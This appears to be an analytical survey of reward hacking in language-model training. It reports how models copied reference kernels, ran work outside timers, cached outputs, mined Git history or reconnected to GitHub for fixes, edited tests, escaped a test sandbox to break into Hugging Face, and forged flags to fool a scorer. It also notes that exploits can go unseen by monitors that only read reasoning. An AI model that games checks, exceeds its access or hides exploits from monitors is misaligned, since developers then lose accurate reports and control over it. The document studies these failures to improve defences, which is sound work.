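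A copy of the PyTorch reference is correct and exactly as fast, so it scores 1.3. A correct kernel that the policy writes itself scores 0.8 if it runs at half the reference's speed. Copying therefore scores higher until the policy can write kernels that beat PyTorch. Before training, even QwQ-32B, the larger model that the team later used, averaged 0.53 times PyTorch's speed. That average takes the fastest of many attempts at each task and counts failures as zero.

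Baronio and colleagues attribute the hacking to the effect shown in the earlier example of sixteen answers, because a weak model writes no correct kernels and only its hacks earn any reward. They therefore switched to QwQ-32B, which could solve more of the tasks legitimately. They also began giving zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's neural-network functions or the Python keywords that the hacks relied on. These rules will occasionally reject a good kernel that uses a banned word harmlessly, but a policy can easily learn to avoid the word.

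The stronger model then used a subtler exploit. On tasks that combine several operations, it wrote CUDA for simple ones, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the compute-heavy convolution in PyTorch. The team responded with stricter checks that gave a score of zero to any answer containing a PyTorch functional operator.

Both the copying and the unfinished conversion broke an instruction in the published prompt, which requires the model to replace the PyTorch operators with CUDA kernels and forbids most of PyTorch's neural-network module. The reward was also badly written, because the team put the rule in the prompt but at first didn't check it when scoring.

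KernelBench ran the reference implementation immediately before the policy's kernel, and the kernel could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct results still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the output could therefore pass. This could happen through an ordinary bug, without the policy breaking any instruction. Baronio and colleagues fixed the flaw by running the policy's kernel first. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists a kernel that does nothing, the extreme form of this exploit, among common hacks. *TritonRL*, which describes another model trained to write kernels, calls reward hacking a common issue across this kind of work.

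### Work outside the timer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model on KernelBench, using the reference kernel's running time divided by the generated kernel's as the reward. A graphics processor can work through several queues of operations, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main stream. The model wrote code that ran operations on extra streams it had created, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. For example, if both kernels take 10 milliseconds but the generated one occupies the main stream for only 0.1 milliseconds, it appears to be 100 times as fast as the reference.

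Li and colleagues found that 82 of 250 kernels, about a third, exploited a timer that could stop before every stream had finished. The apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. They changed the evaluation to wait for every stream before stopping the timer, and noted that rewording the prompt alone would not have been enough.

The team's precautions against noisy measurements could not have detected a kernel that ran its work outside the timer. They ran each kernel repeatedly for 30 minutes on its own processor, and the reward was the median of seven averages. When a speedup exceeded 3, they repeated the measurement on a second processor and accepted it if the results differed by less than 10 per cent. But the kernel would also run its work outside the timer on the second processor, so the repeat measurement would confirm the false result.

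They describe three other exploits:

| Exploit | How it raised the reward | Does the published prompt forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra streams | Operations ran where the timer didn't measure them | No |
| Lazy evaluation | The kernel returned a placeholder, and the calculation ran only during the later correctness check | Not clearly |
| Smaller tasks | The code reduced the batch size or other dimensions | Yes |
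| Caching | The code returned an earlier output when a new input had the same memory address | Yes |

A cached output should be wrong for a new input, but the correctness check allowed small differences, and a few cached outputs passed. Li and colleagues don't say whether the prompt already banned caching and smaller tasks when the policy first used these tricks. If the team added the bans afterwards, the policy had broken no explicit rule. Using extra streams is a legitimate way to speed up a program, so the fault in that case is clearly in the measurement.

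GitHub users discovered the lazy evaluation, which the team now blocks by checking that the output is an ordinary array with allocated memory. The abstract on the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1* still claims an average speedup of 17.7 times and a peak of 449. A commenter who tested five kernels found little or no speedup, under 1.5 times in each case, after fixing the measurement and removing settings that PyTorch already offers. The team replied that it had fixed the timing and added stronger comparisons. The paper now reports an average of 3.12 times, a median of 1.42 and a peak of 120.

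The original average of 17.7 is so close to the 18 produced by the timing flaw that the first published result probably included the exploit. Removing hacks may not account for the whole drop to 3.12, because the commenter had also objected to weak baselines. But such averages are easily distorted. If the other 168 kernels had averaged 3.12, the 82 that exploited the timer would have had to average about 48 for the overall average to reach 18.

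Li and colleagues write that such exploits cannot be anticipated before training. That seems too pessimistic about the timing exploit, since a programmer could have tested the timer with a two-stream kernel. They designed their general defences expecting more exploits to appear. When a reward jumps, a second model examines the code, and its prompt includes the three most similar cases from a database of past hacks. This check should work best on variants of known exploits, and an exploit that gains a few per cent at a time may never trigger it.

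They also limit each normalised reward to between −1.5 and 1.5. A single exploit among sixteen answers would then get +1.5 instead of +3.87, so it would spread more slowly, but training would still reinforce it. They chose 1.5 because they consider a kernel 1.5 times as fast as the reference a significant improvement. However, the limit is in standard deviations, which have no fixed relation to speed.

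### Looking up the fix

The policy writes one program at a time in kernel tasks, but in software-engineering tasks it acts as an agent, running commands in a copy of a real project over many steps and then submitting a change that must pass the project's tests. Developers usually build these tasks from bugs that someone has already fixed, so the copy's Git history may contain the fix.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that the official environments for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, had not properly deleted the commits (saved changes) that contained the solutions. In an experiment with Qwen3-32B, the team counted commands that could reveal these commits, such as the one that lists the project's full history, and reports that the model tended to hack during reinforcement learning. The count is a rough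 measure, because an agent may list the history for an innocent reason or find the fix with a command that wasn't counted. The team adopted SWE-bench's correction for its own training environments and reports that repeated checks found no reward hacking in its model.

The Qwen team applied similar protections to Qwen3-Coder-Next, deleting branches, tags and remotes (links to online copies of a project). In later stages of reinforcement learning, the agents found new ways to get the solutions. They tried to reconnect the local copy to GitHub, or to download the project's history again with standard tools. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* says that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had reported this behaviour before. It doesn't state how often the behaviour occurred, but it plots performance on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, with and without a block on these commands.

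The team blocks any command that contains both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and tells the agent that the action is prohibited. It left network access on because agents need it to install packages and read documentation. After inspecting agents' actions by hand, the team concluded that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated".

That conclusion depends on the quality of the inspection, and the rule has gaps. An agent could save the address with one command and use it in another. It could also install a later release of the project as a package, which needs no repository link and may contain the fix. With the block in place, the average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130 during training. The team interprets this as growing skill at long tasks, which is plausible, but the extra steps also gave the agents more chances to get around the rule.

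Removing recorded fixes may not stop a model from looking up the answers to synthetic tasks either. The Qwen team produced about 800,000 tasks, some by inserting bugs into existing projects. The public copy of such a project never had the inserted bug, so a model could get the answer by downloading that copy, even though nobody had ever written a fix.

These agents arguably broke no instruction. The Qwen team mentions no ban on looking up solutions before the message that agents received when they were blocked, and a programmer who found a published fix for a bug would normally use it. The team wanted to reward skill at repairing code, but the tests measured only whether the code worked. However, an agent that tried another route after receiving the message would be ignoring an explicit prohibition.

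The Qwen team says it removed Git remotes, branches and tags when testing every model in its comparison. Its own agents had got round that protection in training, and the description of the tests doesn't mention the block on reconnecting to GitHub. Any model that reconnected during the tests could therefore have scored higher than its programming skill warranted.

Agents can copy existing solutions without using the network or the project's history. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes one agent that copied a finished implementation from a folder left over from building the software, and another that recovered the code from a parallel source directory and then repaired the import errors. These exploits appeared in both training and evaluation. The team removed the leftover copies and the history that revealed solutions. It also isolated and restored the test files so that agents could not raise their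 scores by editing them, a form of cheating that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported in their own models.

### Environments built to study hacking

The kernel and repository exploits arose while developers were trying to train useful models. Researchers also build environments with a known exploit to study how hacking develops. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic data, trained them with reinforcement learning in such an environment, and then measured hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of short programming problems. The hacking rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3 per cent before either stage of training to 38 per cent after both. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3 per cent after fine-tuning to 17 per cent after reinforcement learning.

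This is better evidence than the training reports provide that a habit learned in one faulty environment can spread to other tasks. In a pipeline that mixes many kinds of coding task, a flaw in one kind may therefore affect the model's behavior on the others. But the percentages can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces hacking, because the researchers chose an environment where the exploit was available from the start.

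## Olmo 3 and what released data, code and checkpoints let outsiders test

To measure how often ordinary training produces reward hacking, researchers would need the prompts, verifiers and intermediate checkpoints of a model trained for people to use. Ai2 has released all of these for Olmo 3.

### What Ai2 published

Ai2 used verifiable rewards mainly for mathematics in OLMo 2. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues extended them to programming, instruction following and general chat. Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a 7B model, with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, following the approach of R1-Zero.

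Olmo 3.1 followed on 12 December. Ettinger and colleagues had extended the reinforcement-learning run for the 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300. This took another 21 days on 224 processors, which would cost about $226,000 at $2 per processor-hour. The update also added a 32B Instruct model and longer RL-Zero runs in mathematics and code.

For the reinforcement-learning stage, outsiders can use:

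| Released material | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| About 105,000 prompts for Think and 172,000 for Instruct, plus separate RL-Zero sets | Look for wrong reference answers and weak tests |
| Training code, including the verifiers | Score new answers by the same rules as in training |
| Checkpoints | Find out when a habit began |
| Training logs | Follow a run without repeating it |

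The list of releases doesn't include the answers that the policies wrote during training, so anyone looking for exploits has to sample new ones from the checkpoints. The Think models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during training. At that length, sixteen answers to each of 1,000 prompts would come to at least 160 million tokens. A university group could generate that many, but it would be much more work than reading saved answers.

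### Four kinds of reward

Each prompt in Olmo 3's training mix belongs to one of four domains, and the domain determines how the answer earns its reward:

| Domain | Think prompts | Instruct prompts | Reward | What could score well undeservedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 64,000 | 1 if the answer matches the reference | A right answer from wrong working |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | 38,000 | 1 if the answer meets every constraint | An answer that ignores the task |
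| Code | 23,110 | 20,000 | Share of tests passed, or 1 for passing all (the team tried both) | A program that fails on inputs the tests leave out |
| General chat | 21,387 | 49,950 | 0 to 1, from an LLM judge | Anything the judge overrates |

Olmo 3's instruction-following reward is stricter than the one in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, which added up credit for each constraint. An Olmo 3 prompt can have up to five constraints, and an answer that misses any of them gets no reward. But a string of keywords that satisfies all of them still gets full reward.

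For chat, Ettinger and colleagues used Qwen3 32B as the judge, with its reasoning mode turned off. Unlike the closed judge used for DR Tulu, Qwen3 32B has public weights, and the team published its prompts. An outsider can give it the empty answers that fooled judges in Zhao and colleagues' study, such as a colon or "Thought process:", and see how it scores them. This test would be worth running because an earlier Qwen judge of the same size did worse than smaller ones in that study.

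### Short tests and slow programs

The clearest account of a faulty reward in Olmo 3's development is *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a blog post published on release day by the Ai2 researcher who led the models' post-training for code. The researcher had GPT-4.1 rewrite each programming problem, solve it and write tests for it. Reinforcement learning on these problems raised scores on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short functions, but helped much less on LiveCodeBench, which uses competition problems.

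The author read the policies' programs and found that the policies were learning brute-force solutions, which try every possibility and take too long on large inputs. GPT-4.1's tests were all short, so slow programs passed them. The same programs ran out of time on LiveCodeBench, which has larger inputs.

This is a borderline case of reward hacking. A brute-force program solves the problem as stated, and a human programmer might write one first. But the reward was supposed to measure the skill that LiveCodeBench tests, and a policy could earn full reward without it. "Verifier error" describes the fault well, because the tests were systematically too lenient and training reinforced the programs that passed as a result.

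The author switched to a data set called SYNTHETIC-2, whose tests came from real programming competitions. Some tests were hundreds of megabytes long, and the first run crashed when the machines ran out of memory. The author then moved the tests to a cloud service, but LiveCodeBench scores were still disappointing. As a check, the author trained directly on the benchmark's own problems, and the scores still didn't come close to the maximum. Weak tests were only part of the problem, because the base model hardly ever produced efficient algorithms for the reward to reinforce. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model helped a great deal.

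Ettinger and colleagues leave this episode out of their account of reinforcement learning. They mention tests that penalise slow programs only in a note on why the team needed a cloud service. The released models still learned partly from model-written tests. The paper's table of data sources and description of the tests imply that the GPT-4.1 procedure supplied the tests for 12,070 of the 23,110 code prompts for Think (52 per cent) and for all 20,000 for Instruct.

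The procedure has another weakness, which anyone with the data can look for. It kept a problem if GPT-4.1's solution passed more than 80 per cent of the tests, and it removed the tests that the solution failed. Suppose the solution mishandles an empty list, and one of ten tests correctly checks for that. The solution passes the other nine, so the problem is kept without the test that catches the mistake. A policy that makes the same mistake will then earn full reward.

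### Does mixing domains prevent over-optimisation?

Ettinger and colleagues describe over-optimisation most directly when they compare training on one domain with training on the mixture. When they trained a 7B model on constraint prompts alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower scores on AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary requests, as Pyatkin and colleagues had also found. A run on the mixture reached similar IFEval scores and kept its AlpacaEval score high. The team attributes this to the chat judge, whose reward keeps the model writing well-formed answers.

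The judge can only have this effect indirectly, because it scores only answers to chat prompts. An empty answer that meets every constraint earns the same reward in both runs. Mixing the two kinds of prompt may still help, since the same weights produce both kinds of answer and improvements learned on chat prompts could carry over to constraint prompts. Comparing the two runs' answers to constraint prompts would show whether they did.

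The team published this comparison as curves, without giving the scores in the text. The scores of the finished models, all trained on mixtures, give a more varied picture:

| Model | IFEval, before and after | IFBench, before and after | AlpacaEval 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 75.9 → 88.2 | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 82.0 → 85.6 | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
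| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 87.3 → 88.8 | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

The Think model fits the team's explanation. But the 32B Instruct model lost almost ten points on AlpacaEval, even though chat makes up a larger share of the Instruct prompts (29 per cent) than of the Think prompts (20 per cent). The drop shows that including a chat judge in the mixture doesn't guarantee that chat scores will hold up, but it doesn't establish hacking. The same stage of training raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 35.2 to 67.8, and a model that improves so much at competition mathematics may change its style in ways that AlpacaEval's judge scores lower. The team doesn't discuss the drop in its findings on the Instruct models.

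The mixed run also earned less training reward in each domain than a run on that domain alone, yet it did as well or better on the tests. Ettinger and colleagues plotted this for chat, instruction following and mathematics, and they suggest that mixing may have prevented some reward hacking. Another possible explanation is that the mixed run included less training in each domain. If four domains share each batch equally, 1,000 steps of a mixed run include as much mathematics as 250 steps of a mathematics-only run. The mixed run's mathematics reward would then be lower even if neither run involved reward hacking. The team found a similar pattern in RL-Zero, where they describe each domain in the mixed run as "under-optimized".

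Less practice doesn't easily explain the good test scores, though. A policy that had only learned less mathematics should do worse on mathematics tests, unless training in the other domains helped. To test the two explanations, outsiders could use the released code and prompts to compare the runs after equal numbers of mathematics answers and check by hand how many of the rewarded answers deserved the reward.

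The single-domain run on constraint prompts over-optimised, so the team's statement that removing the KL penalty did not lead to over-optimisation can apply only to the mixture. The team reports no comparison with a run that kept the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty would have helped.

Olmo 3.1 Think is the most interesting model to examine for over-optimisation because its run was three times as long as the original. Its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1, or about 60 more of the benchmark's 300 prompts, and the team stopped for lack of computing power while scores were still rising. IFBench checks only whether answers meet the constraints in the prompt, so the gain doesn't show whether they remained useful. Both the 750-step and the 2,300-step models are public, so an outsider could collect answers from each that meet the constraints, show a judge the full prompt, and ask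 which answers do the task better.

The Olmo 3 team chose the final Instruct checkpoints partly on average performance and answer length, and partly on a "vibe test", in which people try the model and look for bad behaviour. Testers found undesirable behaviour in a 7B model trained with a 16,000-token limit and a 32B model trained with an 8,000-token limit, although the limits had barely changed the test scores. The team doesn't say what the behaviour was, so readers can't tell whether it was related to the reward.

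In their account of reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues also don't show or count answers that earned undeserved reward. Lambert and colleagues showed such answers for Tülu 3, including the five empty paragraphs about a pen. Olmo 3 is the more open release, but Tülu 3's report gives readers a better idea of what over-optimised answers look like.

### Rewards that carry no information

A rise in test scores is poor evidence that a reward works if a meaningless reward would also have raised them. The 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training with random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little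 or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

The result is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. Suppose a coin toss decides the reward for each of sixteen answers, and eight of them get 1. GRPO gives those eight an advantage of +1 and the rest −1. Correct answers are as likely as wrong ones to be among the eight, so their average advantage over many questions is zero.

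One explanation is clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how far an update can raise a token's probability. Suppose the cap is a 20 per cent rise. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches the cap at 0.012, but one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it, because a rise of about 11 per cent takes its probability to 1. Once a token passes the cap, random rewards can no longer push its probability up but can still push it down. The policy would then drift towards whatever it already tended to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help with these problems.

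Contamination is another explanation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. If the model has memorised many of the problems, almost any training might make it more likely to recall the answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this idea with several useless or harmful rewards. One was randomly 1 or 0 with equal probability, one rewarded only wrong answers, and one rewarded answers that matched the model's most common wrong answer. On a new set of problems, which the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

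*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. However, the study treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as one that had leaked into its training text. Questions the model had learned to solve would also fit this description, so the evidence partly assumes the memorisation it is meant to show.

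There is also evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, model strength, from research that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping effect too small to matter. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few of them. If fourteen of sixteen answers are correct, a coin toss will reward only one wrong answer on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's output is. The paper infers that its training questions were new to Qwen2.5-Math because the model's published list of sources doesn't include them. Outsiders can't check that list because they can't search the training text.

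The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes results in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematical, but did little for its MATH score when the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The paper also points out that a reward for wrong answers, unlike a random reward, carries information about correctness, because computing it requires the verifier.

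A test-score gain under random rewards is not reward hacking, because the policy has nothing to exploit. If a coin toss decides the reward, every answer earns 0.5 on average, so the average reward stays flat even when the test score rises. Such a gain can mislead developers who credit it to the reward, whereas reward hacking misleads those who take a rising reward as progress.

### The random-reward test on Olmo 3

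Ettinger and colleagues used this finding to check for contamination. They trained the Olmo 3 base model on the RL-Zero prompts and gave each answer a random reward of 0 or 1. They reasoned that if the model had memorised the test questions, this training should bring out the answers and raise its scores. Scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark, which the team takes as evidence that its decontamination worked.

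The result is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how reliably random rewards reveal contamination. If Qwen's gains came from its habits rather than its memory, a contaminated model without those habits might show no gain either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 20 per cent chance that the tests had leaked, and that a clean model never improves under random rewards. A flat result would then lower the chance of a leak to about 2 per cent if the check detects 90 per cent of contaminated models, but only to about 11 per cent if it detects half of them.

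Outsiders can't use Qwen models to work out how often the random-reward check detects contamination, because they don't know exactly what the models' training text contained. They can with Olmo 3, by adding test questions and answers to the data for a late stage of the base model's training, repeating that stage, and running the check on the result. If the scores rose, the flat curves for the original model would be much stronger evidence that it wasn't contaminated.

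Because Ai2 has published the training data, outsiders can also search it for test questions that the original filter may have missed. When Ettinger and colleagues cleaned the RL-Zero prompts, they removed those that shared at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences. They ignored matches made up mostly of single characters, since mathematical notation produces many of these by accident. The filter could therefore miss a leaked question that consists largely of formulas, or one that has been paraphrased.

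### Exploits planted in Olmo 3

Outsiders have mostly used Ai2's models to study hacking that they set up themselves, as in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. The most ambitious of these studies, in March 2026, was an open replication of Anthropic's 2025 finding that a model that learned to hack its coding tasks also behaved badly on unrelated tests. Anthropic's models and training environments are private, so the replication used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

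The researchers took competition programming problems and left three exploits open. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, quit early with a code that signals success, or add a configuration file that interferes with the testing software. They removed problems that a strong model could solve at the first attempt, so few honest solutions earned reward alongside the exploits.

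In some runs, the prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. In others, the researchers fine-tuned the model beforehand on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the exploits. They then taught it to follow instructions using 100,000 of Ai2's examples and began reinforcement learning without any hints. Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints let them train on the documents before post-training, as Anthropic had done with its own model. For GPT-OSS, they had to start from the finished models.

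All four models learned to hack under most settings when the exploits were in the prompt. With the invented documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The different starting points make it hard to say whether this difference comes from the models themselves.

The misbehaviour on unrelated tests was much less consistent. The researchers used six tests adapted from Anthropic's, with a stricter judge, because the original grading had counted gibberish and confusion from smaller models as misalignment. The Olmo runs with invented documents gave these rates, in per cent:

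| Run | Average of six tests | "Frame Colleague" test | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first | 12.8 | 65 | 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, second | 10.0 | 39 | 4.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B, first | 6.3 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B, second | 5.7 | 15 | 3.8 |

Most of the effect comes from one test, and results on that test varied greatly between repeated runs. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with the exploits disabled. The 32B model that hacked clearly misbehaved more than its control. The difference was less clear for the 7B model, because its control had also drifted towards misbehaviour. Training on the invented documents about hacking had already made the 32B model misbehave more before any reinforcement learning, so part of the final rate may come from those documents rather than from hacking during reinforcement learning.

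Later experiments on other models had mixed results. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found more misalignment in models that hacked than in models that didn't on most of its measures. Models that had learned about the exploits from invented documents scored worse on all ten measures than models that had learned about them from a prompt. Another group trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on a wider range of exploits without describing them in advance. Both models came to hack often but showed almost no misbehaviour on the tests from Anthropic's study. These results suggest that the documents contribute to the wider misbehaviour, although the experiments also differ in models, tasks and amount of training.

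The Olmo replication also compared paired runs with the KL penalty coefficient beta set to 0 and 0.02. Unexpectedly, the policies trained with the penalty more often wrote reasoning that tried to solve the problem honestly, then submitted an exploit anyway. This may be because the penalty applies to every token. The reasoning is long and the exploit is short, so a policy incurs little penalty if it keeps ordinary-looking reasoning and changes only the final program. In Tülu 3, a stronger penalty was associated with fewer empty answers, but here it may have made exploits harder to detect from the reasoning. The researchers had only a few runs and present the link as tentative.

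They released the environments, documents, settings and trained checkpoints, but not their training code, which depended on internal systems. The checkpoints were enough for one reader to run a further test, deleting all the reasoning from a hacking model's output and having the model continue from there. It still submitted an exploit in all 20 attempts, while its attempts to solve the actual problem got much worse. In that model, at least, the exploit didn't depend on the written reasoning, so a developer who monitored only the reasoning could have missed it.

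## What closed developers' accounts contain and what they leave out

Researchers used Olmo 3 to repeat Anthropic's 2025 study because Anthropic had kept its own models and training environments private. Closed developers publish accounts of reward hacking, and some are more candid than the open reports about what the model did afterwards. But these developers seldom explain how they calculated the reward, so readers can learn what happened but can't test the developers' explanation for it.

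### Rewards described only by their purpose

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led ChatGPT to flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behavior partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

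OpenAI doesn't explain what the primary reward measured or how much weight each reward carried, and the weights affect which replies score highest. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.58. At 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.58. Another developer who wanted to use ratings safely would need to know roughly what weight led OpenAI's combined reward to favour flattering replies.

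OpenAI's explanation is also untested. The company calls its account an early assessment and does not describe a training run without the ratings reward. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data in the same update.

But OpenAI is candid about how it missed the problem. Results on its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. The report on Olmo 3, by contrast, doesn't describe the bad behaviour that its informal testers found.

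OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. It traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select in ChatGPT. OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained those words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the data sets in the audit.

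OpenAI doesn't give the number of data sets, but the smallest number that fits the percentage is 21, of which 16 would have favoured the creatures. If the reward were unbiased and the data sets independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3 per cent of the time. The bias was therefore probably real even if the audit was small. Its size is unknown, because OpenAI reports how often the creature answers scored higher but not by how much.

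This is a borderline case of reward hacking. OpenAI wanted the model to be playful, and a goblin can be a playful metaphor, but the reward favoured such metaphors so strongly that the model overused them.

### How often, and how far it spread

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt was present.

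OpenAI gives a plausible explanation for some of the later spread. Developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, so a habit that one reward encouraged can enter the next model's training data. OpenAI found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding product. The reports on R1, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 don't trace any single habit from a reward into unrelated conversations.

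Anthropic measures reward hacking before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document describing the model's tests, lists it among the subjects of the alignment assessment. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for both models on tasks with no legitimate solution:

| Test | Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | No added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
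| Impossible coding problems | Instruction against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer's screen | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer's screen | Instruction against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Hacking is easy to count on impossible tasks because an honest attempt can't succeed. The resulting rates are weak evidence of how often a model hacks in ordinary work, where most tasks have a solution. They also don't measure how often the policy hacked during training, because Anthropic ran these tests outside the training environments. Anyone could run similar tests on R1 or Olmo 3, since they require only the finished model.

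Anthropic also studied the effects of extensive reward hacking by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments it knew to be hackable (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

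The environments came from Anthropic's production training, which makes the study more realistic than one with planted exploits. But the researchers picked them for their flaws, so the results can't show how a model turns out when only a few environments are faulty. Outsiders can't vary the proportion of faulty ones because they don't have the model or the environments.

### Cheating that grew during training

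In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data sets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, also covers the training of the unreleased research model behind most of the activity.

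In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent exploited a flaw in this setup to reach the hidden program, then copied it and submitted the copy, which earned a positive reward. The kernel-writing models took the same shortcut when they copied the PyTorch reference, but they didn't have to bypass a restriction to reach it.

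Another agent had to publish a post with a specific last-updated time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gained administrator access to its own environment and changed the time from there. The reward was again positive, although the real fault was in the task, which the agent could not complete with the tools it had.

OpenAI says most cheating is more mundane, and usually consists of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. The Qwen and Xiaomi teams reported the same about their coding agents. OpenAI adds that finding a shortcut is sometimes what a developer wants, which makes it hard to say what counts as cheating.

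OpenAI says that both cheating and probing of infrastructure became more common during training. It provides a graph of probing over part of one run, but nothing beyond the statement itself for cheating, and it doesn't identify the step at which either began. It also says that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it doesn't count or list them.

These trends come from searching the models' written reasoning afterwards, which can mislead if the share of cheating that the models mention changes during training. A policy that cheats in 5 per cent of tasks throughout a run, but mentions a fifth of those cases at the start and all of them at the end, would appear to cheat five times as often by the end. OpenAI says its models were highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the graders, but it doesn't report whether they were equally explicit early in training.

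In OpenAI's tests, hacking was concentrated on tasks that the models couldn't solve honestly. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. GRPO's arithmetic also favours exploits on questions that the policy can't answer, but it can't have produced this pattern directly, because ExploitGym was a test and the models weren't learning from their scores. They had either picked up the habit beforehand or worked it out during the test.

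### Two explanations of the same attack

OpenAI says the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after examining about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

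Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had little need for an answer key, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the "flag", the data that proves success, for any task. But the agents believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had no such check, and the flags alone would have passed.

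The two explanations require different fixes. If agents are hunting for solutions, a developer should hide the solutions better. That won't help if agents can forge a valid answer, in which case the scorer has to check how an agent got its flag. OpenAI does mention attempts to trick the grader, but a reader with only its report would probably start by hiding the solutions, which is the wrong fix.

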